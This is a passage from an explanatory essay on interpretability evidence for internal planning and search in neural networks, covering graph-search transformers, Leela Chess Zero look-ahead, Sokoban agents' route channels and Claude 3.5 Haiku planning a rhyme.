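In the second merge, A copies the set stored at C, the furthest node it has reached. C has also merged once, so its set already contains D and G. If every set covers $d$ steps, copying the set of a node $d$ steps away extends the reach to $2d$ steps. Three merges can cover 8 steps and four can cover 16, whereas climbing one edge at a time adds only one step per layer.

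Saparov and colleagues traced which attention operations mattered on 2,000 inputs. They found a chain of merges that accounted for the answer on almost all of them, and their method did not find such chains in an untrained network. Each merge can at most double how far the search reaches, and many merges fell short of that because they didn't use the largest sets available. A network trained on searches of up to 12 steps also solved searches of 13 and 14 steps, but none longer.

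In ordinary random graphs, the goal is usually one or two steps away, and a network trained on those graphs did poorly on longer searches. The researchers therefore generated training graphs in which heuristic shortcuts don't work and all search lengths are equally common. Even then, networks had more trouble learning as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help.

If the network stores such a set for every node, then A and P are both present as candidates. The tracing followed only the merges along a correct route, however, so it doesn't show that the network gives P a low value and rejects it. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes attention heads that could supply such a value. They give each node the score

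$$z = F + BA - 2Bm - B$$

where $A$ is 1 for a child of the current node and 0 otherwise, $m$ is 0 for a node not yet visited, and $B$ is a number at least as large as any $F$. For a child, $F$ is positive exactly when the goal is within a fixed number of steps. With $B = 10$, an unvisited child with $F = 1$ scores 1. A child that can't reach the goal in time scores 0, and a node that isn't a child scores −9 or −10 if $F$ is 1 or 0. This design has candidates, a value and a way to choose, but a positive score shows only that the goal is near enough. It doesn't identify the shortest route.

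### A rook that has not moved yet

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. In normal play, a separate search program explores future positions and runs the network on them. Interpretability researchers turn that program off and run one forward pass of the network on each position. The network still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, so it either has very good heuristics or does some of the looking ahead internally. It is a transformer with 15 layers and one token for each of the 64 squares.

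For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on its internal state at h4, where nothing happens until the third move.

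They tested this with activation patching, copying the network's activations for one square at a time from a run on a slightly altered board into the run on the original board. They picked alterations that had a large effect on Leela's choice and a small one on the weaker network's, to avoid simple heuristics that both networks share. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

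One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the attention entry that links these two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million entries in the network, cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe modelled on that head predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

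A sceptic can reply that Leela is recognising learned patterns rather than looking ahead. A player who has seen many sacrifices on g6 may recognise the position and play the knight move without calculating, and a detector for that pattern might well include the h4 square. Filtering out the puzzles that the weaker network solves removes only the easiest patterns.

The best evidence that the network does more than recognise the current position comes from heads whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from reading that move's target square, and they did the same for other pieces. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for pieces other than the one moving had little effect. In the example, the rook isn't on h4 yet, so the network seems to compute what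 the rook would attack from there.

### Two lines of play, but no scores

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela chose about half the time each. Disrupting one line by patching its third-move square often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network considers both.

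That is good evidence that the network represents candidate moves, but it isn't yet evidence that the network assigns each one a value. The probabilities of the legal moves must add up to one, so weakening support for one move raises the other's share, even if separate detectors support the two moves and nothing compares them.

Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak effects from the seventh. The same head in layer 12 served different distances, which makes a separate memorized rule for each distance less likely. Probes could read the opponent's replies, but those replies had no significant direct effect when they landed on a square of their own. A search through chess moves would normally depend on them. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

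### What a lens sees in Leela

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to Leela and entered each layer's preferred moves in a tournament. These are the resulting ratings, with layers numbered from 0 to 14:

| Moves read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
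| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (final) | 2268 |

Play improves unevenly with depth. The rating rises 89 points between layers 5 and 10 and more than 1,100 after layer 11. Through the middle layers, a layer's ranking of the moves barely correlates with the final ranking. The order changes while the probabilities stay about equally spread out, so later layers are not just amplifying an early favourite. In one puzzle, the favourite went from queen moves to captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move and finally the winning sacrifice.

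The lens readings alone would not have revealed look-ahead. They show which move the network prefers to play now, and these preferences barely improve around layer 10, where the future square matters most according to patching. Skipping layer 12 would be no more informative, because it would remove the relevant head along with 23 others.

The lens did reveal that in many puzzles the winning move ranked first at some layer but lost its place by the end, which the earlier experiments had missed. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", 87% of which involved a sacrifice. In about two-thirds, Leela's final choice was a quiet move instead. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in the forgotten puzzles, where patching gave a similar pattern and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

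The forgotten puzzles also test how Leela selects moves. The network has a second output that estimates which side will win from a given position. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, that output rated the position after the correct move above the position after Leela's chosen move. If Leela selected moves by those values, it would have solved these puzzles. Computing those values takes a separate forward pass for each resulting position, though, so Leela might still use some cruder value internally.

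Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. When they shifted the state at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They calculated the shift from its effect on the final move probabilities, so it may promote risky moves directly, without changing a score for any line of play. A change to such a score would be strong evidence of search. Leela represents future moves and probably candidate moves, but no one has found a value for each candidate or shown that Leela's choice depends on those values.

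### Plans in a Sokoban network

The most complete evidence comes from networks trained to play Sokoban, which are recurrent and convolutional rather than transformers. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The networks keep a set of numbers for every square and update each square from its neighbours, using the same rule everywhere. Three layers run three times before every move, and their state carries over to the next move. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the design in 2019. They trained it with rewards alone and gave it no planning algorithm or model of the game.

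Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict from each square's state the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which a box will next leave it. When drawn on the board as arrows, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at the same time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

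To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the required direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels in which the agent then took the long route, for changes to the third layer:

| Route altered | Vectors from the trained probe | Random vectors |
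|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent followed the altered plan, so the probes weren't just reading a side effect of its decision. This shows that the agent has a plan. Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the agent starts on an impossible route and replaces it with a longer one that works. The agent looks like it is evaluating its route, but a rule that erases arrows leading into walls could produce the same pictures.

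### What extra thinking time does

Holding the agent still for five moves gives the network 15 more passes through its layers, and Bush and colleagues found that the agent's plans improved steadily over those passes. Taufeeque and colleagues reported in 2024 that six such thinking steps raised the proportion of levels solved by 4.7%. On the levels the agent solved only with the extra steps, it would otherwise have placed its first box about four moves too early.

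The agent also learned to gain time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and giving it six thinking steps at the start removes about three-quarters of the early circles. A version trained with the option to stand still for a smaller penalty replaced much of the circling with waiting.

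A network that refines its plans with heuristics could benefit from extra time just as a searching one does. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value for each plan, which would be more specific evidence of search, but their probe for it failed. The benefit of extra time also didn't track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

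### Routes that suppress each other

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came to a different conclusion about the same kind of network. They examined its weights and found they could read the plan without probes. The state holds 96 numbers per square, and 59 of them represent parts of routes. A high value for "box right", for example, means a box on that square will go right. Erasing the memory in those 59 reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

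The weights show how the plan develops:

1. Boxes and targets place positive values on the squares next to them.
2. Each pass extends these values along the route, straight ahead if possible and around a corner if not.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher value survives.

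To study the last step, choosing a route, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good ones. The network represented both at first, then one became slightly stronger and eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. These weights therefore select between alternatives that the network represents at the same time.

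Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers that determine which route is chosen to a value function, because targets contribute positive numbers and obstacles negative ones. But a value function would also reflect the 0.1 that the reward subtracts for every move, and these numbers don't account for a route's length. Shorter routes still tend to be chosen because they connect first. If a route grows by one square from each end per pass, a four-square route is complete after two passes and a six-square route after three. By then the shorter route may already be suppressing the longer one.

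In the search machine for square roots, an experimenter can overwrite a candidate's score without changing the candidate. That isn't possible here, because a single number both marks a route and determines how strongly it competes. Raising that number makes the route win, but that alone wouldn't show that the network compares routes. The evidence for a comparison is the identified mechanism by which one route removes another.

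Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network settles "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The claim is reasonable if a value can be implicit in how routes grow. Read strictly, the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the network has candidate plans and a way of choosing among them but only part of a value. This is consistent with the failure of the 2024 value probe, which tested for a separate estimate of how good each plan was.

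Heuristics are a less convincing explanation here than in chess, because the researchers have identified the weights that extend, erase and choose routes. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different starting points. They also used their account to modify the network, multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4, which helped it solve a 40×40 level even though it had trained only on 10×10 grids. Planning may not require recurrence, since Bush and colleagues report evidence of it in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet.

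### A rhyme chosen in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but writing a rhyme takes some preparation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the new line ended in "habit". When they added a "green" feature instead, the model wrote a line that led up to "green", even though "green" didn't rhyme.

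When the researchers changed the planned word, the words before it also changed, which is evidence that the model doesn't wait until the last word to look for a rhyme. These interventions don't show a search, however. The sound of "grab it" could bring up both words by association, and the stronger one could guide the line without the model comparing how good each line would be. The researchers found candidates and a plan that affects the output, but they did not isolate a value for each word.

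At the line break, an ordinary lens estimates only the next token, so it would probably have missed the plan to write "rabbit" several tokens later. The Jacobian lens has a better chance of detecting the plan because it also measures effects on later positions. Skipping a layer might spoil the rhyme but wouldn't show when the model selected it.

The detailed feature tracing on Claude covers a single poem. A project on the funding site Manifund set out to supply quantitative evidence, after its researchers found that adding a vector to a model's state steers it well towards a chosen family of rhymes. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) proposes much simpler tests than feature tracing and applies them to both rhymes and question answering. Such tests can show how common planning is across models. To find search, researchers would also have to change how the model rates a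 rejected word, without strengthening the word itself, and see whether the model then chooses it.
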